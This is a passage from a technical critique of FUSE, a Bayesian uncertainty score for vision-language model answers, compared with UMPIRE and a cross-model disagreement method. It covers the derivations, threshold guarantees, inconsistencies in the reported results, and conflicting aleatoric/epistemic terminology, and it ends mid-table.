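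The posterior is a distribution over the logarithm of a variance, not over the probability of an error. A $u$ of zero means that the whitened embeddings have a variance of 1, which doesn't directly correspond to an error rate of zero. Zhang and Carlone want the normalized score to match the observed error rate, but Bayes' rule doesn't provide that match. The match depends on how the score is scaled afterward and on how closely errors follow $u$.

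### Deciding whether to answer

FUSE needs a threshold for selective answering. Zhang and Carlone set it with a calibration set of 500 questions with known answers, choosing the highest threshold at which at most 20% of the answers given are wrong.

An error rate of 20% on the calibration set doesn't guarantee 20% on new questions, so they also prove a bound. Let $T$ be the number of thresholds the search considers, at most 501 here, and let $M$ be the smallest number of answered calibration questions it accepts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate among answered questions is at most

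$$0.2 + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2T/\delta)}{2M}}$$

The guarantee is weak for a calibration set of this size. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 0.31 if the system must answer at least 400 of the 500 questions and 0.42 if it must answer at least 100. The actual error rate may well be much closer to 20%, since the bound allows for the worst case over all thresholds. The proof also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, so the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of images.

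### How little the prior counts

In the toy case, the input contributed a fifth of the result. In the real method, its contribution depends on $n$ and $d$. Zhang and Carlone sample 50 answers from the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, whose internal vectors have 5,120 numbers. *Verify Probe for LLaVA-1.5-13B (hallucination detection)*, an error detector others built for this model, takes inputs of the same size.

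The paper on FUSE doesn't report the resulting values of $a$ and $\tau^2$, but they follow directly from its formulas. The mean $a$ is about 426.8 and the variance $\tau^2$ is about 0.0196. The precision of the evidence is then

$$\frac{n^2}{\tau^2} = \frac{2500}{0.0196} \approx 127{,}000$$

This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0028 for $\hat{u}$. The table shows how the toy case changes with the prior's variance when the evidence has this precision.

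| Prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ | Weight of the prior | Posterior mean (prior 0.4, evidence 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.7999 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.797 |
| 0.0001 | 7% | 0.771 |
| 0.00001 | 44% | 0.624 |

The prior has a noticeable effect only when its variance is close to 0.00001, which means the image and question would have to predict $u$ to within about 0.003. Otherwise FUSE's score is practically the same as one based on the answers alone. In the "tennis" example, the posterior mean would be 0.2001 instead of 0.32.

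Sampling fewer answers doesn't solve the problem. The precision is approximately $nd/2$, where $nd$ is the total number of coordinates in all the answer embeddings. That total is 256,000 for the full sample, and even five answers give a precision of about 12,800. The model treats each coordinate as an independent measurement of the same variance, and that many measurements would determine it almost exactly. But the coordinates of real embeddings all derive from a few words of text, so they contain far less independent information.

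One could get a more realistic variance by sampling several batches of 50 answers to the same question and measuring how much $\hat{u}$ changes from batch to batch. If it typically changed by 0.1, the evidence would have the variance of 0.01 assumed in the toy case, and the prior would have some influence.

### Repeated answers

If two sampled answers are identical, the determinant is zero, so $V$ and the posterior mean are both minus infinity. UMPIRE's determinant would also be zero in this case without its constant $\epsilon$. Identical answers have probability zero under the normal model, but they occur often when answers are short. In the baseball team example, the model gave two of its answers twice each in five samples.

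FUSE's published formulas contain no constant to prevent this. Zhang and Carlone report finite scores for questions with repeated answers, so their software presumably adds such a constant or does something equivalent.

Adding the constant makes the score finite but breaks the connection between $V$ and $u$. Suppose that distinct answers have whitened embeddings at right angles to each other, with a variance of exactly 1 per coordinate, so that $u$ should be zero. Take $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ as an example. If all 50 answers differ, $\hat{u}$ is close to zero as it should be. Other cases work out as follows:

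| Sampled answers | $\hat{u}$ |
|---|---|
| 50 different answers | 0 |
| 25 answers, each given twice | −13.1 |
| One answer, given 50 times | −26.3 |

Each additional repetition lowers $\hat{u}$ by roughly half a unit. If one batch of answers to a question has one more distinct wording than another batch, their estimates differ by almost 200 times the standard deviation that FUSE assumes. The score can still be useful for ranking, because repeated answers indicate that the model is less uncertain. But the score's size depends largely on the number of distinct wordings and on an arbitrary constant, and the calculated variance $\tau^2$ no longer describes its error.

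Repeated answers can also make whitening impossible. Whitening requires the inverse of a $5{,}120 \times 5{,}120$ covariance matrix, which exists only if the embeddings vary in all 5,120 directions. A repeated answer to the same question adds no new direction. If the matrix were estimated from 500 questions, the model would have to give more than ten distinct answers per question on average. With fewer distinct answers, whitening would require more questions or some further correction.

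### Fitting the prior

Zhang and Carlone describe two incompatible ways to choose $\alpha_0$, $\beta_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$. In the main text, they use questions with known answers to fit a regression that predicts error rates from $s$. In the appendix, which the main text cites for details, they fit the constants to the spread of the sampled answers, without using any known answers. Their step-by-step algorithm follows the appendix.

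The appendix method combines the prior with the evidence equation to predict $V$ from $s$:

$$V \mid s \sim \mathcal{N}\big(a + n(\alpha_0 + \beta_0 s),\; \tau^2 + n^2\sigma_0^2\big)$$

It then chooses the constants that make the observed values of $V$ most probable. If every question has the same number of answers, this is the same as fitting an ordinary regression line to the points $(s, \hat{u})$. The variance $\sigma_0^2$ is the scatter around the line minus $\tau^2/n^2$, the tiny part due to sampling under the model.

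FUSE learns $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ from answer disagreement, without correctness labels. Zhang and Carlone argue that leaving out the labels keeps information about the model's performance out of the prior, which keeps the two sources of uncertainty separate. The separation is only partial, because the prior becomes a forecast of how much the answers will disagree. If vague inputs caused errors but no extra disagreement, $\beta_0$ would be near zero, and the prior would not reflect the ambiguity that disagreement fails to reveal.

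This method also practically guarantees that the prior has no influence. For the prior to have as much weight as the evidence, $s$ would have to predict $\hat{u}$ with a typical error of about 0.004, whereas a single repeated answer moves $\hat{u}$ by about 0.5 in the calculation above. Even if $s$ predicted $\hat{u}$ to within one unit, the prior's weight would be less than one part in 100,000.

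Fitting the prior to error rates instead would put the two estimates in different units. The prior mean would be a probability of error, such as 0.3, while $\hat{u}$ is the logarithm of a variance and could be −13, so their average would have no clear meaning. The prior would again have almost no influence. When single questions are scored as right or wrong, a regression leaves a residual variance of around 0.2, which would give the prior a weight of about 0.004%.

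### Answers to one question lie close together

The embeddings of the answers to one question cluster around a nonzero mean specific to that question. The answers to a question about color, for example, are mostly colors, and the same image and question influence all of their embeddings. FUSE, however, models the embeddings with a normal distribution centered on zero, under which they would point in all directions.

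Zhang and Carlone subtract the mean of all answers to all questions before whitening, rather than a separate mean for each question. In one paragraph of their justification, they call the distribution zero-mean and also describe the answers as draws around a single latent mean. The two descriptions agree only if every question has the same mean answer.

The effect on the score is smaller than one might expect. Let $\rho$ be the squared length of a question's own mean divided by the average squared length of the deviations from it. If the mean points in a direction of its own, it enlarges only one of the $n$ dimensions of the box and raises $\hat{u}$ by approximately

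$$\frac{\log(1 + n\rho)}{n}$$

With 50 answers, that is 0.08 for $\rho = 1$ and 0.17 for $\rho = 100$. These shifts are large compared with the assumed standard deviation of 0.0028, but small compared with the effect of repeated answers. Subtracting each question's own mean would remove the shifts, but the formulas would then have to use $n-1$ dimensions, because vectors that add up to zero can't span an $n$-dimensional box.

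Whitening has a related weakness because $\Sigma_r$ should describe how answers to the same question vary, but it is estimated from all questions, so it also includes differences between questions. If "red" and "blue" differ along different directions than "red" and "second base" do, whitening with this matrix won't make the coordinates independent with equal variance.

### Embeddings of length 1

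Zhang and Carlone write that they follow Lau and colleagues in normalizing the answers' embeddings, but their own appendix describes whitening, whereas UMPIRE scales every vector to length 1. If FUSE also scaled the vectors to length 1 after whitening, it would remove the information about $u$, which the evidence is supposed to measure, because under the model a larger $u$ makes all the vectors longer without changing the angles between them.

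The remaining quantity is the volume spanned by standardized vectors. In *On the Log Determinant of Sample Correlation Matrices under Gaussianity*, Zhao (2026) studies the log-determinant of correlation matrices, which is twice the logarithm of such a volume. For 50 independent random directions in 5,120 dimensions, the expected log-determinant is about −0.24, regardless of $u$.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 before whitening would not help, because $u$ could then not vary between questions. The model implies that the vectors' average squared length is $e^u$ times the sum of the variances in $\Sigma_r$, so this product would have to be 1 for every question.

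The angles between real answers vary from question to question because some answers are more alike than others, and UMPIRE uses this variation. A version of FUSE with vectors of length 1 could therefore still detect disagreement, but the equation $V = nu + \log\det(\Omega\Omega^\top)$ would no longer explain why, and subtracting $a$ and dividing by $n$ would not recover a hidden $u$.

### The answer weights

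FUSE also gives more weight to answers that the model considers improbable, because sampled answers differ in reliability. Each answer gets the weight

$$w_i = \exp\big(2\alpha(1 - p_i)\big)$$

and its embedding is multiplied by $\sqrt{w_i}$. As in UMPIRE, this adds a separate term to the log-determinant, here $\sum_i \log w_i$. FUSE then corrects the constant $a$ for the weights. With $\bar{w}$ as the average weight, the corrected value is

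$$a_w = a + n\log\bar{w} - \frac{n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{\nu} - 1\right), \qquad \nu = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Zhang and Carlone interpret $\nu$ as the effective number of answers, which is lower when a few answers have most of the weight. In the formula, however, the added terms approximate $\sum_i \log w_i$. The posterior uses $V - a_w$, so FUSE adds the weights to $V$ and then subtracts almost the same amount.

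Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and half of the 50 answers have a $p_i$ of 0.6 and the other half 0.1. The weights add 65.0 to $V$, and the correction subtracts 65.7. The estimate $\hat{u}$ changes by only −0.013, which is within the approximation error. The exact value of $\sum_i \log w_i$ is known for every question, and according to the appendix on fitting the prior, $a$ may include it. If it does, the weights would cancel completely.

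The correction is consistent with the model because, if $u$ is the spread of the embeddings, recovering $u$ requires removing whatever the weights add. But then there is no reason to use weights.

UMPIRE defines $p_i$ as the probability of the whole answer, which keeps each weight between 1 and $e^{2\alpha}$. Zhang and Carlone instead define it as the average log-probability per token, which is never positive and has no lower limit, so the weights have no upper limit and the approximation becomes unreliable. The table gives the net change in $\hat{u}$, calculated from the formulas with $\alpha = 1$, when improbable answers have a probability of 0.1 and all others 0.6. For Zhang and Carlone's definition, these are probabilities per token.

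| Improbable answers among 50 | $p_i$ is a probability | $p_i$ is a log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.013 | −0.68 |
| 1 | +0.013 | +3.70 |

With log-probabilities, a single improbable answer raises the score considerably, while 25 of them lower it. The weights should have the opposite effect, because a model that gives many improbable answers is usually less certain than one that gives only one.

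With probabilities, the weights cancel almost exactly, so FUSE loses a useful signal. UMPIRE keeps the weights in its score as the term $\alpha Q$. In experiments by Lau and colleagues, $Q$ alone ranked errors better on average than semantic volume alone.

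## What the FUSE experiments show

FUSE's formulas give the prior almost no influence on the score, so FUSE should rank answers much as it would using only the sampled answers. Yet Zhang and Carlone report that including the prior clearly improves results, and that FUSE outperforms every method they compared it with. Some of their figures contradict each other, so it is hard to tell how large the improvement is and what causes it.

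### The setup and the main results

Zhang and Carlone ran the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5, in its 13-billion-parameter version, on VQAv2, OK-VQA and AdVQA. They sampled 50 answers per question and graded answers by exact match. For each experiment, they set aside 500 questions with known answers for calibration.

Zhang and Carlone compared FUSE with seven other methods. Five of them also appear in the UMPIRE experiments: UMPIRE, semantic entropy, EigenScore, length-normalized entropy and Neighborhood Consistency, the method based on rephrased questions. The other two, LoFreeCP and CLM, come from conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers that include an acceptable one with a guaranteed frequency. Each computes a number to decide whether an answer belongs in the set, and they used that number as an uncertainty score. Neither method was designed to produce such a score, so their low AUROCs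 (0.67 to 0.77) are weak evidence of how well they build answer sets.

| Measure | Method | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| | UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |
| ECE (lower is better) | FUSE | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| | UMPIRE | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.056 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
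| AURAC | FUSE | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.793 |
| | UMPIRE | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.902 | 0.734 | 0.742 |

FUSE's advantage over UMPIRE in expected calibration error (ECE) is too small to be strong evidence that it is better calibrated. The difference is 0.005 on VQAv2 and 0.004 on OK-VQA, while Lau and colleagues give margins of ±0.004 and ±0.012 for UMPIRE's ECE on these datasets. Zhang and Carlone don't report margins of error or the number of test questions.

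FUSE also uses labeled questions in this comparison, while UMPIRE doesn't. When Lau and colleagues applied Platt scaling to UMPIRE with labels for 20% of the questions, its ECE fell to 0.008 on VQAv2, 0.019 on OK-VQA and 0.012 on AdVQA, well below FUSE's values. They used 1,000 to 3,000 labels per dataset instead of 500, but Platt scaling fits only two constants, so it may not need that many. A fair test would apply the same scaling to both methods.

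### The lead over UMPIRE

The differences in AUROC are larger, ranging from 0.011 to 0.023. But UMPIRE did better in its developers' own experiments, which used the same model and datasets.

| AUROC | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSE | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| UMPIRE, as run by Zhang and Carlone | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| UMPIRE, main results of Lau and colleagues | 0.872 | 0.750 | 0.780 |
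| UMPIRE, their test of the separate terms | 0.881 | 0.753 | 0.787 |
| $Q$ alone, same test | 0.882 | 0.756 | 0.787 |

FUSE scores 0.002 higher than UMPIRE on VQAv2, 0.008 higher on OK-VQA and 0.009 higher on AdVQA, where UMPIRE's scores come from the test of the separate terms. On the same datasets, FUSE scores 0.001, 0.005 and 0.009 higher than $Q$, the average of one minus each answer's probability. The two papers may have used different test questions, so these differences are only a rough guide. It is unclear whether FUSE ranks errors any better than $Q$, which needs no embeddings, prior or labels.

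The sampling method may have put UMPIRE at a disadvantage. Lau and colleagues sampled at a fixed temperature of 1 and found that most methods worked best near that value. Zhang and Carlone used Monte Carlo temperature, which draws answers at varying temperatures, so the probabilities in $Q$ no longer come from the distribution that produced the answers. In Lau and colleagues' test on 3,000 VQAv2 questions, UMPIRE reached 0.861 with three answers, about the same as the 0.862 that Zhang and Carlone report with 50.

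Both papers give the true positive rate for error detection at false positive rates of 10% and 1%. For the five methods they share, that makes 30 rates across the three datasets, and 28 agree to within 0.001. For example, both list 0.629 and 0.230 for UMPIRE on VQAv2. This would be very surprising if Zhang and Carlone had sampled new answers by a different method, especially since the AUROCs differ by up to 0.016. The simplest explanation is that they took most of these rates from the UMPIRE experiments, although they don't say so. If so, the detection rates for FUSE and the methods it is compared with come from different answers.

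FUSE's reported advantage over UMPIRE is small at these limits on the false positive rate. At 10%, FUSE detects 64.4% of the errors on VQAv2, compared with UMPIRE's 62.9%, and 37.2% on OK-VQA, compared with 36.8%. The largest difference is at 1% on VQAv2, where FUSE detects 26.9% and UMPIRE 23.0%.

In contrast, the AURACs that Lau and colleagues report for UMPIRE (0.967, 0.810 and 0.809) are all higher than FUSE's. AURAC depends heavily on how often the model is right, so these higher values don't show that UMPIRE is the better method. The five methods tested in both sets of experiments all have AURACs between 0.041 and 0.052 lower in the FUSE experiments, which would happen if the model got fewer of the test questions right.

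### Changes that cannot affect the ranking

Zhang and Carlone also tested versions of FUSE with one part changed or removed.

| Version of FUSE | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| Different threshold rule | 0.881 | 0.757 | 0.788 |
| Posterior mean only | 0.880 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| Logistic function of the posterior | 0.877 | 0.751 | 0.785 |
| Evidence constants fitted by regression | 0.872 | 0.751 | 0.779 |
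| All constants tuned on labels | 0.872 | 0.752 | 0.774 |
| No answer weights | 0.864 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Evidence alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Prior alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |

The second, third and fourth rows should have the same AUROCs as the first. Under the alternative threshold rule, the system answers a fixed share of the questions instead of limiting the error rate. This changes where the system stops answering but not the scores. Using only the posterior mean removes the standard deviation term, which is the same for every question under the published formulas. The logistic version therefore also depends only on the posterior mean, and if it rises with that mean, as it should, it keeps the questions in the same order.

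The reported AUROCs nevertheless fall by up to 0.008 with the new threshold rule, 0.004 without the standard deviation term and 0.011 with the logistic function. The full method leads UMPIRE by 0.011 on OK-VQA and by 0.021 and 0.023 on the other two datasets. Using the logistic function should have no effect, but it removes almost all of the lead on OK-VQA, where the AUROCs become 0.751 for FUSE and 0.750 for UMPIRE. The true positive rate falls even more. At a false positive rate of 10% on VQAv2, changing the threshold rule lowers it by 0.016, slightly more than FUSE's lead of 0.015.

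Newly sampled answers are unlikely to explain shifts of 0.008 or 0.011, even if each version was a separate run, because Lau and colleagues give margins of only ±0.001 to ±0.002 for UMPIRE's AUROC on these datasets. Random variation should also improve some results. Zhang and Carlone report 24 figures for each version, and all 48 for the threshold change and the mean-only version are worse than the full method's. Many of these figures depend on each other, but even with six independent comparisons (two versions on three datasets), the full method would do better in all six by chance only once in 64 times. The full method's figures might be the best of several runs, or the versions might differ in ways that the descriptions leave out.

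The effect of the answer weights is also puzzling. Without them, FUSE has almost the same AUROCs that Zhang and Carlone report for UMPIRE, so nearly all of its lead over UMPIRE seems to come from the weights. According to the formulas, however, FUSE adds the weights and then subtracts almost the same amount, so they should have little effect. The evidence-only AUROC fits the formulas better. It is within 0.005 of EigenScore's on every dataset, as expected if the weights cancel and only the spread of the embeddings remains.

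### Why does the prior do worse than chance?

Adding the prior to the evidence raises AUROC by 0.030 on VQAv2, 0.015 on OK-VQA and 0.033 on AdVQA. Zhang and Carlone take these gains as support for combining the two sources. But the prior alone ranks answers backward. On OK-VQA, it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen correct one only 23% of the time.

A score with an AUROC well below 0.5 is still informative, because reversing it turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$. The reversed prior would score 0.678 on VQAv2, 0.770 on OK-VQA and 0.717 on AdVQA. On OK-VQA, that beats the full method's 0.761, and it would require no sampled answers. If the result is real, it is the most useful one in these experiments, but Zhang and Carlone don't discuss it.

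The prior's AUROC is hard to reconcile with the correlation between its score and the error rate, which is computed over bins and is positive on all three datasets (0.304, 0.515 and 0.373). An AUROC far below 0.5 means that errors become rarer as the score rises, which would normally make the correlation negative. The correlation could still be positive if the bins have equal width and a few nearly empty ones at the top happen to have high error rates, because every bin counts equally. A reversed sign in one of the two calculations would also explain the mismatch.

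On VQAv2, the prior's AURAC of 0.336 conflicts with the results of the full method. Let $t_i$ be the position of wrong answer $i$ in the ranking, from 0 for the most trusted answer to 1 for the least trusted. With a large number $N$ of answers,

$$\mathrm{AURAC} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} \log\frac{1}{t_i}$$

For a given accuracy, AUROC determines the average position of the errors in the ranking but not how spread out they are. With both fixed, AURAC is highest if the errors are all next to each other and lowest if they are divided between the two ends. Any pair of AUROC and AURAC values is therefore possible only for some accuracies. The full method's AUROC of 0.883 and AURAC of 0.940 are possible together only if the model answered at least about 75% of the questions correctly. The prior's values, 0.322 and 0.336, are possible only if it answered at most about 57% correctly.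 The two pairs therefore can't describe the same graded answers. Either the test questions differed, or at least one value comes from a different calculation or a mistake.

There are several possible explanations for the backward ranking:

- **A reversed score.** The test of the prior may have treated the score as confidence instead of uncertainty. The prior would then work as intended, and only the reported AUROCs would be wrong.
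- **A reversed variance.** The variance formula printed for GroVE, the method from which FUSE takes its prior, has two signs the wrong way round. Software that followed it would give familiar inputs the highest variance. If the model does better on familiar inputs, the ranking would come out backward.
- **A real effect.** Vague inputs may simply be easier. A question such as "Is it sunny?" could fit a great many photographs and still be simple to answer, while a precise question may ask for a rare fact. Grading may add to this, because exact match with several reference answers is more lenient when people gave different answers.

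The last explanation is compatible with a useful prior if the test ranked questions by the raw statistic $s$, the average log variance of the input embeddings. A negative fitted slope $\beta_0$ would make the prior mean $\alpha_0 + \beta_0 s$ rank answers in the right direction. But it would also mean that clearer inputs lead to more uncertainty, which contradicts the reason for using the embeddings' variance to measure ambiguity.

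If the prior mean ranks answers backward, the reported gain from adding it is hard to explain. If the prior and the evidence follow bell curves, with the same widths and correlation for right and wrong answers, averaging in a backward signal can improve the ranking only when the two signals are negatively correlated among equally correct answers. The correlation would have to be below −0.44 on VQAv2 and below −0.80 on AdVQA. On OK-VQA, no correlation would be low enough. The fitting method in Zhang and Carlone's appendix makes such negative correlations implausible, because it sets the slope so that the prior mean rises with disagreement on the calibration questions.

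A prior mean that ranks in the right direction could produce gains of the reported size only if it had enough weight, and the precision that the formulas assign to the evidence would leave it with practically none. Readers could check much of this with the fitted values of $\beta_0$ and $\sigma_0^2$ or with the software, but Zhang and Carlone publish neither value and link to no code. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted their paper as a poster for 2026, and its conference page has no code or reviews either. Lau and colleagues' 2026 paper on UMPIRE doesn't compare that method with FUSE.

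### Confident wrong numbers

Zhang and Carlone show ten example questions and describe two as failures, both with numerical answers. In one, the model dated an aircraft to 1940, and the normalized FUSE score was only 0.03. The other asked "How many calories does this meal contain?", and all five answers shown are "1000". The score was 0.10, although a photograph can't establish a meal's calories that precisely.

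They treat this as a problem with numerical answers and plan to investigate it. Numbers do make spread harder to measure when the sampled answers differ, because the embeddings of different numbers lie close together, as in Lau and colleagues' counting example. But if the model keeps repeating "1000", there is no spread to measure, and the same would be true of a repeated wrong word. Two selected examples aren't enough to tell whether repeated errors are more common with numbers.

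The calorie question also shows why it matters that the weights based on token probabilities nearly cancel in FUSE. The average probability per token was 0.62, and Zhang and Carlone note that it reflected uncertainty that FUSE missed. If "1000" consisted of four tokens with that probability each, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.15. UMPIRE's $Q$ would then be about 0.85, a strong sign that the answer may be wrong. Token probability wouldn't have helped with the aircraft, where it was 0.79.

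In two examples that Zhang and Carlone count as successes, a single odd answer has very different effects on the score. When asked why animals would do what a picture shows, the model answered "Play" four times and "Blend" once, and the score was 0.22. When asked what energy source a bus uses, it mostly answered "Electric", with one "Gas", and the score was 0.74. Zhang and Carlone suggest that the high score reflects both the odd answer and the lack of information in the picture. For the lack of information to matter, the prior would need to have a noticeable influence. The difference between the scores could also come from how far apart the embeddings are, or from the rest of the 50 sampled answers.

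### What the threshold guarantees

FUSE sets its threshold so that at most 20% of the answered calibration questions are wrong. With at least 100 answered questions, the published bound guarantees only that the true error rate is at most about 42%, at 95% confidence. Part of the gap arises because the bound has to allow for the search picking a threshold at which the answered calibration questions happened to be easy.

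Zhang and Carlone derive the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. For one threshold with $M$ answered questions, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than $\eta$ is at most $e^{-2M\eta^2}$. To account for the search over thresholds, they multiply this limit by the number of thresholds, which is at most 501.

The inequality is also loose. For a single threshold chosen in advance, with 20 errors among 100 answers, an exact binomial calculation would give an upper limit of about 28% on the error rate. With the published bound, reducing the limit to 25% would take about 2,400 answered questions from a calibration set of 4,000.

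The experiments don't show how close the actual error rate comes to 20%. AUROC and AURAC summarize performance over all thresholds, and Zhang and Carlone don't report the error rate or coverage at the threshold they chose. Even with those figures, VQAv2 would be a weak test of the rule. If the model is right at least 75% of the time, a system with a perfect ranking could answer at least about 94% of the questions within the 20% limit, so it has little to reject. OK-VQA and AdVQA would be more informative because the model makes more mistakes on them.

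## Disagreement between models, and which uncertainty is which

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling it more often won't reveal the error, but a different model may answer differently. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use such differences to find errors that repeated sampling of one model misses. All their tasks were text-only, and their main experiments used text models, so the results are only indirect evidence about questions that involve images.

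### Comparing a model with itself and with others

The method checks the answers of one reference model against those of $m$ auxiliary models. It samples $n$ answers from each model and computes the similarity $s$ between pairs of answers from the cosine of their embeddings. If $r_k$ is an answer from the reference model and $r_j^{(i)}$ an answer from auxiliary model $i$, the scores are

$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i,k,j} s(r_k, r_j^{(i)}), \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{TU} - \mathrm{AU}$$

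Hamidieh and colleagues call the disagreement among the reference model's own answers aleatoric uncertainty (AU). They call the disagreement between its answers and those of the other models total uncertainty (TU), and the difference, TU minus AU, epistemic uncertainty (EU).

LLaMA wrongly answered the question about the Stanley Cup with "the detroit red wings" in every sample. In a hypothetical comparison with four other models, two always name Montreal, one always names Toronto and one always names Detroit. If similarity is 1 for the same team and 0 otherwise, AU is 0 while TU and EU are both 0.75, so the comparison reveals an error that LLaMA's own samples could not.

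Hamidieh and colleagues present total uncertainty (TU) as the sum of aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU). AU is the reference model's disagreement with itself, and EU is its disagreement with the auxiliary models minus AU. AU therefore cancels in the sum, and TU measures only disagreement with the auxiliary models. Self-disagreement still counts toward TU if the auxiliary models include the reference model. The description of the experiments suggests that they do, which would give self-disagreement a weight of one fifth.

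EU alone can be misleading. If the other models always answer "Montreal" and the reference model answers "Montreal" and "Detroit" equally often, AU and TU are both 0.5, so EU is zero even though the reference model is wrong half the time. If the reference model answers "Montreal" 60% of the time, EU falls to −0.08.

### Confident errors

In the main experiments, Hamidieh and colleagues used five text models from different developers (Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Granite), each with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used each model in turn as the reference on the first 100 prompts of each of ten datasets, and graded the answers with a larger Llama model. To keep the number of samples equal, they computed AU from ten answers by one model and TU from two answers by each of the five.

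The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five reference models, along with the number of errors each model made.

| Dataset | AU | EU | TU | Errors per model in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 29–42 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 3–7 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 3–9 |
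| NQ-open (questions from real users) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 40–63 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 35–50 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 20–35 |

TU beat AU on average on every dataset, with the largest gains on HotpotQA, CoQA and WMT16. The gains on CoQA and WMT16 depend on fewer than ten errors per model, so HotpotQA is much better evidence. The models answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly on average. Rejecting the most uncertain fifth raised accuracy on the rest to 66% with AU and 69% with TU.

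Hamidieh and colleagues' most relevant finding for repeated errors is that, among the answers on which a model agreed with itself most, EU was significantly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. They pooled the datasets and defined this group as the 5% of answers with the lowest AU. The difference shrank as AU rose. Since EU and TU are almost equal when AU is near zero, other models must have disagreed more with confident wrong answers than with confident correct ones. They report the EU result as a difference between two distributions, so it doesn't show what share of the confident errors a threshold would catch.

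The result is evidence against an earlier procedure from Xue and colleagues, which uses less compute by consulting a second model only when self-disagreement is intermediate. The procedure would not check confident errors, where self-disagreement is low.

More samples from the same model don't replace a second model. On TriviaQA, sampling 20 answers from one model instead of 5 raised the AUROC of AU by at most 0.06, to between 0.71 and 0.84. One answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93.

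The size of these gains is uncertain because some published figures conflict. TU's AUROC for Granite on TriviaQA, with two answers from each of five models, is 0.784 in the main results but 0.89 in the test that varies the number of samples. For WMT16, the averages in a test of different weights for AU and EU are 0.315 for AU and 0.384 for TU, far below the main results. TU is better than AU in both versions.

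### When other models help

Models may disagree because they don't know the answer and guess differently, or because the question has several valid answers and each model prefers a different one. EU rises in both cases. Hamidieh and colleagues found that EU predicted errors best on datasets where the models answered the same questions correctly ($r = 0.72$) and worst where each model succeeded on different questions ($r = -0.72$). They recommend it for tasks with one correct answer that most models would phrase similarly.

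The method also fails when all the models make the same mistake. When Hamidieh and colleagues used auxiliary models made by adding noise to the reference model's weights, these helped less than models from other developers. VLMs may have a similar problem. Many follow LLaVA's design, and models with the same image encoder might misread a blurred photograph in the same way.

### Opposite names for the same measurement

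Hamidieh and colleagues call disagreement among one model's answers aleatoric uncertainty, while in FUSE, Zhang and Carlone call it epistemic. The names differ because the two groups hold different things fixed.

Hamidieh and colleagues follow the usual approach, in which epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which model is right. Any randomness that remains after choosing a model is aleatoric. For a numerical answer $y$ to an image and question $q$, with model weights $\theta$, the law of total variance gives

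$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid q, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid q, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the spread of answers within each model, averaged across models, and the epistemic term is the spread of the models' average answers. Kendall and Gal's formula for depth prediction has this form.

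Zhang and Carlone instead keep the weights fixed and treat the meaning of the input as unknown. They write $Z$ for the embeddings of the image and question, $x$ for the hidden meaning that their Gaussian processes infer from $Z$, and $r$ for the embedding of an answer:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r \mid Z) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \mid Z}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid x)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{x \mid Z}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x]\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

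Here, doubt about the meaning is aleatoric. Zhang and Carlone attribute the variation that remains once the meaning is fixed to the model's limitations, so they call it epistemic.

Both formulas are mathematically correct. The law of total variance holds for any unknown quantity and doesn't determine what each term should be called. The first term in both formulas measures the spread of answers within one fixed model, but it has opposite labels in the two.

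Another problem with FUSE's version is that it assumes the answer depends on the embeddings only through $x$, a vector of ten numbers. LLaVA-1.5 never receives $x$. It processes the encoder's full image features and the words of the question instead. The variance of the sampled answers is therefore the total variance on the left of the equation, not the variance for a fixed $x$. By Zhang and Carlone's definitions, the spread they measure includes both kinds of uncertainty.

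### The photograph with two numbers

Liu and colleagues' photographs are a good test of the two formulas. Uncertainty between 42 and 15 should count as aleatoric when the photograph shows both numbers, and uncertainty between 42 and 40 should count as epistemic when it shows only 42. Let $y$ be 1 for the answer "42" and 0 for any other answer. If a model answers "42" half the time, $y$ has a variance of 0.25.

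| Photograph | Answers | Usual formula | FUSE's formula, for one of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
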